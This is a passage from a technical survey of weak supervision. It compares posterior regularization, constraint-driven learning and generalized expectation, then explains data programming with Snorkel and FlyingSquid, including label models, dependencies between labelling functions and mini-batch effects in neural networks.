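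**Posterior regularization** introduces a second distribution $q$. Writing $N(Y)$ for $p_N(b\mid\phi(X,Y))$, the intractable term equals

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_q[\log N(Y)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

Replacing $\mathbb{E}_q[\log N(Y)]$ with $\log p_N(b\mid\mathbb{E}_q[\phi])$ gives the penalized projection. For the usual noise models, this replacement can only raise the value, so the result may overstate how well the model fits the measurement.

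**Constraint-driven learning** restricts $q$ to a single labelling. The average of $\phi$ is then just its value for that labelling, and the term becomes

$$\max_Y\ \log p_N(b\mid\phi(X,Y))+\log p_\theta(Y\mid X)$$

The two-word sentence from the previous section shows the difference. The model gives the words probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 of being verbs, and the rule requires at least one verb.

| Method | Value of the term | Probability of "verb" used in training, first and second word |
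|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian model | $\log 0.44=-0.82$, from the probability of at least one verb | 68% and 45% |
| Posterior regularization | $-0.29$, from the divergence to the nearest distribution with one verb on average | 57% and 43% |
| Constraint-driven learning | $\log 0.24=-1.43$, from the most probable output with a verb | 100% and 0% |
| Generalized expectation | A penalty for averaging 0.5 verbs instead of 1 | None, because the gradient changes the parameters directly |

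Constraint-driven learning gives the first word a definite label on weak evidence, while posterior regularization hardly distinguishes the two words. If the model were almost certain which word was the verb, the two methods would give nearly the same result. The choice between them therefore matters most when the model is still poor.

### Stating the same fact twice

Liang and colleagues object that generalized expectation doesn't coherently combine the overlapping facts people often supply. Their own objective reduces to ordinary supervised training when the constraint features are the same as the model features, and they point out that generalized expectation with its usual distances does not.

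With a squared distance, entering a fact twice doubles its weight. Suppose one source gives 90% as the share of a word's uses that have a certain label, and another gives 50%. The share that minimizes the sum of the two squared distances is 70%. If someone enters the first figure twice, the result moves to about 77%, although the duplicate adds no information.

Suppose each source is accurate to within 25 points. The first allows 65% to 100% and the second allows 25% to 75%, so the average must lie between 65% and 75%. Entering a fact twice doesn't change this range, because the limits are fixed. If posterior regularization used a separate penalty for each constraint instead, it would also count the repeated fact twice.

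Liang and colleagues tested their method on the rental advertisements, using the 33 labelled words described earlier. The results for the other two methods come from the original papers.

| Method | 10 labelled | 25 labelled | 100 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-driven learning | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 |
| Generalized expectation | 74.6 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| Measurements, labelled advertisements only | 67.7 | 75.6 | 81.5 |
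| Measurements, with 33 labelled words | 71.4 | 76.5 | 82.5 |

"Learning from Measurements in Exponential Families" interprets its method's larger gains from extra labels as a sign that measurements combine different kinds of information better. The table gives only weak support for this. The method was the worst of the three with 10 or 25 labelled advertisements, and with 100 it led a method that used a simpler model by only 0.8 points. The word frequencies also came from all 100 labelled advertisements, so the runs with 10 and 25 had some information from the rest.

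### Choosing which fact to ask for next

The Bayesian model can also help choose which question to ask a person, such as "what is the correct tagging of this sentence?" or "which tag does this word usually have?" For each possible question, Liang and colleagues' program draws several possible answers from its current predictions and retrains on each one. It then estimates the retrained model's accuracy on other unlabelled texts, averages the estimates over the answers, and subtracts a penalty for asking.

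The true labels of those texts are unknown, so the estimate relies on the model's confidence. The method also keeps only one value for the parameters, ignoring uncertainty about them, which the researchers acknowledge may be a weakness. Retraining for every candidate and every possible answer is also slow.

A rule that takes less computation is to ask about whatever the model is most uncertain of, as measured by entropy. On a small artificial problem, both approaches were much better than choosing at random, and the full calculation was only slightly better than entropy. The part-of-speech tagging experiments therefore used entropy. They started with ten tagged sentences and added five answers per round, and entropy again did better than random choice. Asking about the most frequent words first did worse than random, probably because those words were too similar to one another.

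*Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009) tests a related approach with generalized expectation, in which the program chooses features, such as words, for people to label. On two sequence tasks, with both simulated and real users, this was more accurate than labelling features without this guidance, and more accurate than ordinary active learning, in which people label whole examples.

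### Direct comparisons

*Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (Bellare, Druck and McCallum, 2009) compared generalized expectation with alternating projections, which has the same objective as posterior regularization with a penalty. The projection and refitting steps of alternating projections can both process the data one example at a time.

The document experiments used the same labelled words as the earlier generalized expectation experiments, and neither alternating projections nor generalized expectation was clearly better. On posts about real and simulated cars and aircraft, macro-F1 was 0.713 with alternating projections and 0.651 with generalized expectation. On the 20 newsgroups, it was 0.680 with alternating projections and 0.704 with generalized expectation.

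The difference was larger for sequences. With 200 unlabelled advertisements, no labelled ones and the same knowledge for both methods, generalized expectation reached 66.6% and alternating projections 61.2%. This may be because the covariance carries information between distant tags. Bellare and colleagues then added the fact that 90% of adjacent tokens belong to the same field, which raised alternating projections to 68.1%. They did not try this with generalized expectation because its gradient would have been too slow to compute, though the later shortcut would avoid most of that work.

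They also compared alternating projections with constraint-driven learning on citations, using the same 11 rules. To forbid repeated fields, they counted repetitions in the whole sequence. That count doesn't decompose, so they estimated the averages with Gibbs sampling, which redraws one tag at a time given all the others. Counting transitions into each field, as described earlier, would have made sampling unnecessary.

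They reported a lead of three to six points over constraint-driven learning. The table puts their results next to the fuller set from 2007.

| Labelled citations | CRF, labels only | CRF, alternating projections | HMM, labels only | HMM, constraint-driven | HMM, constraint-driven, rules at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2 | 74.6 | 55.1 | 71.0 | 77.8 |
| 20 | 79.8 | 85.1 | 70.1 | 79.4 | 86.1 |
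| 300 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 93.5 |

The lead comes from comparing the second and fourth columns of accuracies. But the CRF had many extra features, including lists of author and journal names, and was already seven to ten points more accurate than the HMM without any rules. Constraint-driven learning improved its starting model more, by 15.9 points compared with 12.4 with five labelled citations. With rules applied at prediction time, it was also more accurate than the other method with five or 20 labelled citations. Both methods work, but we can't tell from this experiment which uses the rules better.

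Samdani, Chang and Roth (2012), in *Unified Expectation Maximization*, made a closer comparison by putting posterior regularization and constraint-driven learning on one scale. They added a temperature $T$ to the projection, which gives

$$q(y)\propto p(y\mid x)^{1/T}e^{-\lambda\phi(x,y)/T}$$

At $T=1$, this is posterior regularization. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on fewer outputs. In the two-word sentence, the first word's probability of being a verb is 57% at $T=1$, 63% at $T=0.5$ and 94% at $T=0.1$. As $T$ approaches 0, this probability approaches the 100% that constraint-driven learning would assign. In general, $T=0$ only approximates constraint-driven learning, because the rules are still enforced on average rather than for each output.

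They trained word alignment models in both directions with the agreement constraint and chose $T$ using 50 hand-aligned sentence pairs. The table gives the alignment error rate in percent for the English-to-foreign direction, where lower is better.

| Languages and sentence pairs | EM | Posterior regularization | Approximate constraint-driven learning | Tuned $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, 10,000 | 23.54 | 10.63 | 14.76 | 9.10 |
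| English–French, 100,000 | 16.31 | 8.16 | 9.17 | 7.05 |
| English–Spanish, 10,000 | 33.92 | 22.24 | 28.19 | 20.80 |
| English–Spanish, 100,000 | 24.48 | 19.49 | 21.62 | 18.75 |

The best temperatures were between 0.5 and 0.7. Posterior regularization was better than approximate constraint-driven learning in every row, most clearly with less text.

The result was different for finding relations between names, such as "works for" or "located in", where Samdani and colleagues had labels for 5% to 20% of the data. The tuned method was better than posterior regularization at every amount of labelled data, but only slightly better than approximate constraint-driven learning.

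Their tagging experiments, which used no constraints, suggest that this may be because committing to the model's best guesses helps once those guesses are reasonably good. Ordinary soft EM at $T=1$ was the most accurate when training started from uniform guesses, but a lower temperature was already better when it started from a model trained on just five or ten labelled examples.

### Which method to use

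If the rules decompose and there are few or no labels, posterior regularization is a sensible first choice, and lowering its temperature is easy to try. Constraint-driven learning suits rules that a program can check but not decompose, provided there are enough labels to train a usable first model. Generalized expectation is most attractive for classifiers, where the covariance takes little compute. In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens, $|s|$ the number of labels and $B$ the number of partial labellings in the beam.

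| Consideration | Generalized expectation | Posterior regularization | Constraint-driven learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that don't decompose | Needs sampling or another approximation | Needs sampling or another approximation | Can use any rule the search can check, but beam search may miss the best output |
| Need for uncertainty during training | Keeps the full distribution | Keeps the full distribution | Keeps one output, or $K$ outputs with equal weights |
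| Many constraints | Slow with the original gradient; the later shortcut merges them into one feature | One multiplier per constraint, which the projection finds | One penalty per rule, set by hand or estimated from labels |
| Computing cost for a chain | $O(n\lvert s\rvert^3)$ per gradient for single-tag constraints, or $O(n\lvert s\rvert^2)$ with the shortcut | $O(n\lvert s\rvert^2)$ per sweep, with several sweeps per projection | About $nB\lvert s\rvert$ extensions per relabelling, plus the cost of checking the rules |

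## Combining noisy labelling functions: data programming

Generalized expectation, posterior regularization and constraint-driven learning all need a figure for each rule's reliability, such as a target of 90% or a penalty per violation. Data programming estimates that figure by comparing the labelling functions' votes with one another. A label model turns the votes into a probability for each label, and an ordinary classifier, called the end model, trains on those probabilities.

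### From rules to a table of votes

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, describe the first complete software for this procedure. One of their tasks is to find sentences in medical abstracts that report a chemical causing a disease. Each chemical and disease mentioned in the same sentence form one item, and the label is yes or no. Three labelling functions for the task could look like this:

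```python
def causes_between(x):
    if "causes" not in x.words_between:
        return ABSTAIN
    return YES if x.chemical_comes_first else NO

def in_database(x):
    return YES if (x.chemical, x.disease) in KNOWN_CAUSES else ABSTAIN

def far_apart(x):
    return NO if len(x.words_between) > 20 else ABSTAIN
```

The function `causes_between` is a simplified version of one from the Snorkel paper. `in_database` looks the pair up in a list of known effects, but it can be wrong because a sentence may mention a known pair without stating the link. `far_apart` relies on a rough guess that a long gap means no link.

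Running every function on every item produces a table of votes, with one row per item and one column per function. Three figures are worth checking: coverage (the share of items with at least one vote), overlap (the share with more than one) and conflict (the share with votes for different labels). In 2016, Ratner and colleagues reported these figures for four applications that extract facts from text.

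| Application | Functions | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 40 | 29.4% | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| Genomics | 146 | 53.6% | 26.7% | 2.05% |
| Pharmacogenomics | 7 | 7.7% | 0.35% | 0.32% |
| Disease names | 12 | 53.3% | 31.8% | 0.98% |

The label model learns about accuracy only from items where votes overlap. In the pharmacogenomics application, which looks for interactions between genes, votes overlapped on about 5,900 of 1.7 million items and conflicted on more than 90% of those, although two independent functions that are usually right should agree more often than not. A likely reason is that many functions, like `in_database` and `far_apart`, can vote for only one label, so a yes-function and a no-function conflict whenever both vote on the same item. The simplest label models don't account for this, so a high share of conflicts is a reason to recheck the functions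 before continuing.

### Estimating accuracy without a true label

Suppose three functions, A, B and C, vote on every item, with $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. The true label $Y$ is also $+1$ or $-1$, but nobody knows it. The product $v_AY$ is $+1$ when A is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its average is

$$a_A=\mathbb{E}[v_AY]=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

A function that is 90% accurate has $a=0.8$, and a coin flip has $a=0$.

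We can't compute $a_A$ directly, but we can compute how often two functions agree. Since $Y^2=1$, the product $v_Av_B$ equals $(v_AY)(v_BY)$. If A and B make their errors independently, and equally often on both labels, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[v_Av_B]=a_A\,a_B$$

The left side is the share of items on which A and B agree minus the share on which they disagree. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three averages are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives

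$$a_A^2=\frac{(a_Aa_B)(a_Aa_C)}{a_Ba_C}=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64$$

So $a_A=0.8$, and the other two equations give $a_B=0.6$ and $a_C=0.4$. The functions are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate.

The negative square root gives a second solution, in which the functions are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. Such functions would agree with one another just as often, so the method has to assume that the functions are better than chance on average.

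Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, based their label model FlyingSquid on this calculation. With more than three functions, it solves many groups of three and takes the mean or median of the answers. Using a single random group for each function instead lowered performance by an average of 23.8 points. Because the method needs only averages, it fitted simple label models about 170 times faster than earlier software.

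The calculation works badly for functions that are barely better than chance. Three functions with 55% accuracy have $a=0.1$, so their pairwise products average 0.01. With 1,000 items, random variation in each average is about 0.03, which is large enough to hide the signal. Reducing the variation to a tenth of the signal would take about a million items.

### From votes to probabilities

With accuracies in hand, combining the votes is a matter of multiplying odds. If yes and no are equally common, a yes vote from A multiplies the odds of yes by $0.9/0.1=9$. A no vote from B divides them by 4, and a no vote from C divides them by $7/3$. When A votes yes and the other two vote no, the odds are

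$$9\times\frac14\times\frac37\approx0.96$$

The probability of yes is about 0.49, which is nearly a tie. A majority vote would record a clear no.

| Pattern of votes | Share of items | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 98.8% |
| C disagrees | 23% | 93.9% |
| B disagrees | 15% | 84.0% |
| A disagrees | 11% | 50.9% |

In this example, the label model always gives the majority's label the higher probability, so both methods are right on 90.2% of items. The label model's advantage is that it marks 11% of items as almost undecided.

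Whether weighting also changes the labels depends partly on the number of votes per item. Weighting has little effect when there are very few votes, because there is little to weigh, or very many, because the majority is nearly always right. In Ratner and colleagues' Snorkel experiments, weighting beat a majority vote by 7.0 points on radiology reports, which averaged 2.3 votes per item. On two datasets that averaged 1.2 votes per item, it gained only 0.1 points for chemical reactions but 2.8 points for patient notes, so the average number of votes is only a rough guide.

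Real functions also abstain. The 2016 label model gives function $i$ a probability $\beta_i$ of voting and a probability $\alpha_i$ of being right when it votes. For votes $\Lambda$, with 0 for an abstention, the model is

$$p(\Lambda,Y)=\frac12\prod_i\begin{cases}\beta_i\alpha_i & \text{if }\Lambda_i=Y\\ \beta_i(1-\alpha_i) & \text{if }\Lambda_i=-Y\\ 1-\beta_i & \text{if }\Lambda_i=0\end{cases}$$

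Fitting means choosing the $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ that make the observed votes most probable, after summing over both values of each unknown $Y$.

The model assumes that a labelling function is equally likely to abstain whichever label is correct, so an abstention counts as no evidence, and an item without votes gets a probability of 50%. This estimate can be far off when one label is rare. In a dataset of news sentences that may mention a married couple, only 8% of the test items are positive, and 72% get no votes. Papadopoulos, Silavong and Moran (2023), in *A Baseline Generative Probabilistic Model for Weakly Supervised Learning*, replaced Snorkel's label model with factor analysis, which explains all the votes on an item by one hidden number. F1 on this dataset rose by 22 points. On YouTube spam, where the classes are balanced, both methods reached 86% accuracy.

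### Training the end model

The end model trains on the label model's probabilities through the noise-aware loss. For each input $x$ in the unlabelled set $S$, it averages the ordinary loss $\ell$ over the possible labels:

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\ \sum_{Y}p(Y\mid\lambda(x))\,\ell(w;x,Y)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ are the votes on $x$, and $w$ are the end model's weights. In the example where A votes yes and B and C vote no, the loss is 0.49 times the loss for yes plus 0.51 times the loss for no. For a logistic classifier, the slope of this loss with respect to the score is the predicted probability of yes minus the target, 0.49. If the classifier predicts 0.5, the slope is about 0.01, so training moves the score only slightly towards no. With a majority-vote label of no, the slope would be 0.5.

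The end model takes the original input rather than the votes, so it can learn from words that no labelling function checks for. Ratner and colleagues give the example "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". None of their 33 functions voted on whether magnesium caused the disease, but the neural network trained on the other items correctly predicted that it did.

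The end model doesn't always improve on the label model. When Fu and colleagues looked for commercials in television broadcasts, the labelling functions used simple signs such as black frames, and the label model's F1 was 88.4. The end model, a deep network that could use every pixel, reached 92.3. On the task of finding interviews with Bernie Sanders, the label model scored 93.0 and the end model 91.9. One of the labelling functions for that task already used a face classifier trained on thousands of examples, and the end model had too little data to learn as much.

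### What the guarantee assumes

Ratner and colleagues proved in 2016 that the end model improves with unlabelled data as fast as an ordinary classifier improves with labelled data. Halving the error takes four times as many unlabelled items, apart from a logarithmic factor, and can be done without adding functions. In the simplest version of the theorem, each function must vote on 30% to 50% of the items and be right 80% to 90% of the time. The seven pharmacogenomics functions together covered only 7.7% of the items, so the simple version doesn't apply to them.

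The theorem also requires the label model to be an accurate description of how the functions behave. Fu and colleagues dropped this requirement and bounded the damage. Their bound has two terms that shrink as data accumulate and a third that doesn't:

$$2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{true labels}\,\|\,\text{label model})}$$

A KL divergence of 0.01 makes this term 0.28, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1. The bound is a worst case, but collecting more text can't reduce this term.

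The 2016 theorem also assumes that, once the votes are known, the input's features give no further information about the true label. This assumption is harder to reconcile with practice. If it held, the wording of the magnesium sentence would have been useless, because wording would be unrelated to the true label among items without votes. The end model goes beyond the rules only when this assumption fails.

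Success therefore depends on the features and the model. The features must link items that have votes to similar items that don't. If the end model is flexible enough to reproduce the labelling functions exactly, it can reach a low training loss by copying their mistakes. Early stopping, a penalty on large weights and a small labelled set for tuning reduce this risk.

### When two functions are copies

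Now suppose C is an exact copy of B, which is 80% accurate, while A is still 90% accurate and independent of both. This can easily happen when several people write functions for the same task. A agrees with each copy on 74% of items, and the copies always agree with each other, so the averages are 0.48, 0.48 and 1. The same equations give

$$a_A=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.48}{1}}=0.48,\qquad a_B=a_C=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times1}{0.48}}=1$$

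The label model estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and that A is 74% accurate. A disagrees with the copies on 26% of items and is right on about 69% of those, but the label model always gives A's answer a probability of zero when they disagree, so the noise-aware loss can't give the wrong labels less weight. The resulting labels are 80% accurate, while A's votes alone would have been 90% accurate. A majority vote makes the same mistakes.

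A partial copy causes a milder version of the problem. If C repeats B's vote half the time and otherwise votes independently with 80% accuracy, the equations give A an accuracy of 79% and B and C 91%, which is still the wrong order. Snorkel's developers describe an extreme case in which five functions are independent and 99% accurate, and five others all copy the same coin flip. A label model that assumes independence estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the good functions' at 50%.

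More unlabelled data can't fix the three-function example. If B and C really were perfect and A really were 74% accurate, the table of votes would look exactly the same. The remedy has to come from somewhere else, such as a fourth function. Let D be 70% accurate and independent of the others. Each group of three now gives its own estimates:

| Group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 74% | 100% | 100% | |
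| A, B, D | 90% | 80% | | 70% |
| A, C, D | 90% | | 80% | 70% |
| B, C, D | | 100% | 100% | 62% |

If all four functions were independent, the estimates in each column would match. The median gives the right accuracy for A and D but still gives 100% for B and C. FlyingSquid avoids this error by using only groups whose members are independent, which requires identifying the dependent pairs first.

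### Declared and learned dependencies

The 2016 version of data programming lets users declare dependencies between pairs of functions, and it names four kinds:

- **Similar** functions usually vote the same way.
- **Fixing** functions vote where another function has voted and correct its mistakes.
- **Reinforcing** functions vote where another function has voted and confirm its correct answers.
- **Exclusive** functions don't vote on the same items.

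Each declaration adds a term to the label model, which learns the term's strength from the votes. On the disease-name task, declaring dependencies raised F1 by 2.3 points. In the copied-function example, declaring that B and C are copies removes the false confidence but leaves one equation, $a_Aa_B=0.48$, with two unknowns, so the user still needs a third independent function.

Snorkel's developers later found that declaring dependencies by hand was impractical. The dependencies were hard for users to specify, changed whenever someone edited a function, and could differ between datasets. For example, two text patterns may be independent in one collection but match the same phrases in another.

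Bach, He and colleagues (2017), in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, developed a way to learn the dependencies from the votes. For each function $j$, their method predicts its vote from all the other votes, summing over the unknown true label:

$$\min_\theta\ -\sum_i\log\sum_{y}p_\theta(\Lambda_{ij},y\mid\Lambda_{i,\text{others}})+\epsilon\sum_k|\theta_k|$$

If C's vote helps predict B's beyond what the true label explains, the weight linking them becomes large. The penalty $\epsilon$ pushes small weights to zero, and the label model includes only the links that remain.

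The penalty also helps to choose between explanations. With A, B, C and D, B and C may be copies, or they may be perfect while A and D share errors. Both explanations fit the votes with one link. If another independent function, E, is added, the first explanation still needs only one link, but the second needs links between A and D, A and E, and D and E. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the explanation that B and C are copies. This works only if the good, independent functions outnumber the dependent ones.

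There are 4,950 possible pairs of 100 labelling functions. Fitting a label model that included every pair took over 40 minutes, while Bach and colleagues' method took 15 seconds. On simulated data, their method also selected a quarter as many false links. The number of items it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of functions.

The improvement on real tasks was modest. With 233 functions for tagging diseases, many of which searched the same parts of a medical dictionary, F1 rose from 66.3 to 68.9. It rose from 54.6 to 55.9 for chemicals and diseases, and from 88.1 to 88.7 for reading data sheets of electronic parts. Larger failures also happen. One collaborator wrote every word-matching function twice, once for the words as they appear and once for their dictionary forms. The two forms were often identical, and performance suffered badly until the method found the links between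 the functions.

Choosing $\epsilon$ without labels takes some judgement. As $\epsilon$ falls, the number of links grows slowly at first and then rises sharply, and Snorkel picks the value just before the sharp rise. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) instead separates a sparse set of direct links from the correlations that come from the shared true label. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) describes this as a use of robust principal component analysis.

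The copied-function problem also arises in panels of language models that judge other models' answers. Judges trained on similar text tend to share preferences, such as a preference for long answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge beat a majority vote of the panel, as A does in the example above. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that even a weighted majority vote can do worse than the best possible rule when judges depend on one another.

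*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden factors for such shared preferences alongside the hidden true quality. On 12 benchmarks, this cut the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8%. By default, the method treats the hidden factor that explains the most shared variation as quality. If the judges' preference for long answers affected their scores more than quality did, the method would select length instead. The paper suggests using a small set of human ratings as a safeguard.

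### Intervals for label probabilities

*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) allows for any dependencies between labelling functions instead of modelling them, and finds the range of possible label probabilities. It uses expectation constraints, much like those that define the allowed set in posterior regularization. Each constraint requires a labelling function's average error to lie within some margin of an estimate. For any group of items, the method then solves two linear optimization problems to find the smallest and largest share of a given label that satisfy all the constraints.

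In the experiments, the error estimates came from 100 labelled items. Constraints of this kind resolve the copied-function example. Let $r$ be the share of the disagreements between A and B that A gets right. A's accuracy minus B's is $0.26(2r-1)$. If the accuracies are exactly 90% and 80%, $r$ must be 69%. With 100 labelled items, the standard errors are about 3 and 4 points, so the difference in accuracy could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points, which puts $r$ between 56% and 83%. The independent label model's answer of 0% is far outside this range. A second copy of B changes nothing, because it only repeats a constraint.

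Such intervals also show when training labels are unreliable. If the label model gives a group of items a probability above 90% of being positive, but the interval for that group is 50% to 70%, a user shouldn't treat those labels as correct.

Álvarez and colleagues also compute a single probability for each item by minimizing the worst-case log-loss over all the distributions that meet the constraints. The result has the same exponential form as the projection in posterior regularization when that projection starts from equal probabilities for every label. These predictions always lie inside the intervals. In tests on a set of animal images, the intervals based on standard errors always contained the true proportions. A plain majority vote gave better probabilities than FlyingSquid, a label model that makes more assumptions, on five of the eight benchmark datasets.

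### The original experiments

Ratner and colleagues' 2016 experiments started from existing systems that used hand-written rules. Each system applied its labelling functions in a fixed order and took the first vote as the training label, and developers had often spent weeks or more tuning it. The researchers kept the same functions but replaced the fixed order with a label model. They tried end models with either hand-made features or features learned by an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word, and reported F1 scores.

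| Application | Hand-made features, fixed order | Hand-made features, data programming | LSTM, fixed order | LSTM, data programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 35.1 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| Genomics | 55.7 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Pharmacogenomics | 57.2 | 60.8 | 37.2 | 42.2 |

The news score of 37.0 would have won a 2014 competition on the same task. Votes conflicted on at most 2% of items, so the label model could rarely have changed which label an item received. Most of the gain probably came from giving less weight to labels from less accurate functions.

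In the same year, a handful of bioinformatics researchers wrote labelling functions for a disease tagger, without labelled training data. In under eight hours, they had a model within 10 F1 points of a supervised one.

The Snorkel experiments covered a wider range of tasks. For the four text tasks below, the baseline used labels from a database or, for the patient notes, from existing text patterns.

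| Task | Functions | Baseline | Label model | End model | Trained on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 16 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 54.1 | |
| Pain in patient notes | 24 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 81.4 | |
| Chemicals and diseases | 33 | 29.4 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples | 11 | 15.4 | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The end model helped mostly by finding more true cases. For chemicals and diseases, it raised recall from 30.4% to 54.3%, while precision fell from 52.3% to 38.8%. For married couples, the label model did better than the end model. The experiments used small hand-labelled sets to tune the end models.

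To isolate the label model's contribution, the researchers trained the same end models on an unweighted average of the votes. Across six tasks, using the label model instead added between 0.5 and 5.5 points, about 3 on average. On the chemicals and diseases task, training on the unweighted average raised F1 from the baseline's 29.4 to 42.0, and the label model added another 3.3 points. Writing varied functions and training a good end model therefore mattered more on that task than weighting the votes.

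A separate test compared writing functions with labelling by hand. Fifteen researchers, most with little experience of Snorkel, attended a workshop on the married-couples task, and 14 of them wrote functions. They had a day of instruction, including two and a half hours to write functions. The comparison models each trained on seven hours of crowd workers' labels, or about 2,500 items at ten seconds each. The participants' models averaged an F1 of 30.4, against 20.9 for hand labelling, and eight matched or beat the hand-labelled models.

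Hand labelling is at a disadvantage here because only about 8% of the items are positive, so seven hours of labelling would yield roughly 200 positive examples. Scores also varied widely with skill, from 12.0 to 48.7 among the participants, while the researchers' own functions scored 54.2. A label model that pooled all 125 of the participants' functions and learned their dependencies had an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's label model.

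In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used a label model to choose among a language model's answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. The label model combined scores from up to 33 other models. The researchers couldn't rewrite these models as they could a poor labelling function, so they discarded the least reliable ones and used labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often answers were correct. This method beat an unweighted average of the scores by 17.1%. A small end model trained on the combined scores kept 98.7% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

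### What a vote can't express

Expectation constraints require a formula that the training algorithm can work with, preferably one that splits into small parts. But a labelling function can be any program that returns a label, including one that searches a database, calls an old classifier or looks up a crowd worker's answer.

The end model can also be any classifier with a standard loss, trained on the probabilities. It can take a different kind of input from the labelling functions. In one Snorkel experiment, 18 functions used radiologists' written reports to label X-rays, and the end model learned to find abnormalities in the images. It scored 72.0 on AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks abnormal images above normal ones, compared with 76.2 when trained on hand labels.

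But data programming can only use knowledge that can be expressed as votes on single items. The rule that citation fields change only at punctuation marks depends on the labels of two neighbouring tokens, and a labelling function receives only the input, so it can't express the rule. The rule that every sentence has a verb doesn't identify which word is the verb, so it can't provide a vote for any word's tag. Label proportions can't be expressed as votes either, but they can set the label model's starting probabilities.

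Extending the label model can recover some of this knowledge. FlyingSquid's version for video links the true labels of neighbouring frames, although each function still votes on one element at a time. On the Sanders interviews, the end model had an F1 of 91.9 when the label model linked the frames, compared with 8.7 when data programming treated each frame separately.

People also often know that two items belong to the same class without knowing which one. Boecking and Dubrawski (2019), in *Pairwise Feedback for Data Programming*, added a term to the label model that rewards giving such items the same label. They tested it on 4,177 newsgroup posts in five classes, with 16 functions that looked for particular words. A majority vote was 46.9% accurate and an ordinary label model 56.5%. Linking posts with similar wording raised accuracy to 76.0%, partly because the model could use evidence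 from linked posts to label those without votes. Linking posts that contained the same email address raised it only to 59.6%. Both kinds of link were right about 88% of the time, but the email links were concentrated on fewer posts. Using both kinds together gave 69.9%, less than the wording links alone.

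## Carrying the constraints into neural networks

Data programming can train a neural network as easily as any other end model, because it converts the rules into labels before training starts. The other three families apply the rules to the model's own predictions, so they depend on how the model computes those predictions.

### What a deep network changes

A log-linear model has a fixed list of model features, and generalized expectation needs the covariance of each one with the constraint feature. A deep network has no such list, since it learns its own features. This is the easiest change to deal with. If the network gives each label $y$ a score $s_y$ and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way, then

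$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial s_y}=p(y\mid x)\big(\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}[\phi]\big)$$

Backpropagation, the standard method, uses this slope to compute a gradient for every weight in the network. But no counting formula gives the best weights, so posterior regularization has to replace its exact refitting step with gradient steps.

Dynamic programming is harder to replace. It still works for a network that tags each word separately or has a CRF as its last layer, but not for one that writes text one word at a time and conditions each word on everything before it. In that case, two partial sentences that end in the same word can have different probabilities for the next word, so a running sum can't merge them.

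Networks also train on small random batches, which causes trouble for any rule about a whole collection.

### Averages over small batches

Suppose a collection contains four emails, two of them spam, and the target is 50% spam. A model gives the two spam emails a spam probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, so the KL penalty on the whole collection is zero.

Now suppose each training batch contains two emails. Of the six possible pairs, four contain one email of each kind, and their predicted probabilities average 0.5. The other two pairs average 0.9 and 0.1, and each gets a penalty of 0.51. The mean penalty over the six pairs is therefore 0.17, even though the model is right about every email. A useless model that gives every email a probability of 0.5 gets no penalty on any pair. Small batches therefore favour this flat solution, which is already a problem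 when training on label proportions.

The error always has the same sign. The KL divergence is convex, so the expected penalty on a batch average is at least the penalty on the full average, as *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training* (2017) points out. Minimizing the batch penalty therefore minimizes an upper bound on the full one. For two classes, a model that meets its target $g$ and a batch of $k$ inputs that isn't too small, the excess is about

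$$\frac{V}{2k\,g(1-g)}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the predicted probabilities across inputs. For a confident and correct classifier this is $1/(2k)$, or 0.005 with 100 inputs. Training can reduce the excess by making $V$ smaller, which means making the predictions more alike.

*Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction* (Stratos, 2018) derives the gradient bias for two objectives used to sort words into parts of speech without labels. Both objectives contain the logarithm of an average prediction. The bias in the first depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the full average and the batch average, while the bias in the second depends roughly on the difference between their reciprocals. The first objective trained well with batches of 80 examples and reached 78.1% accuracy. The second reached 48.8% and needed batches as large as 10,000 examples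 for its training steps to work properly.

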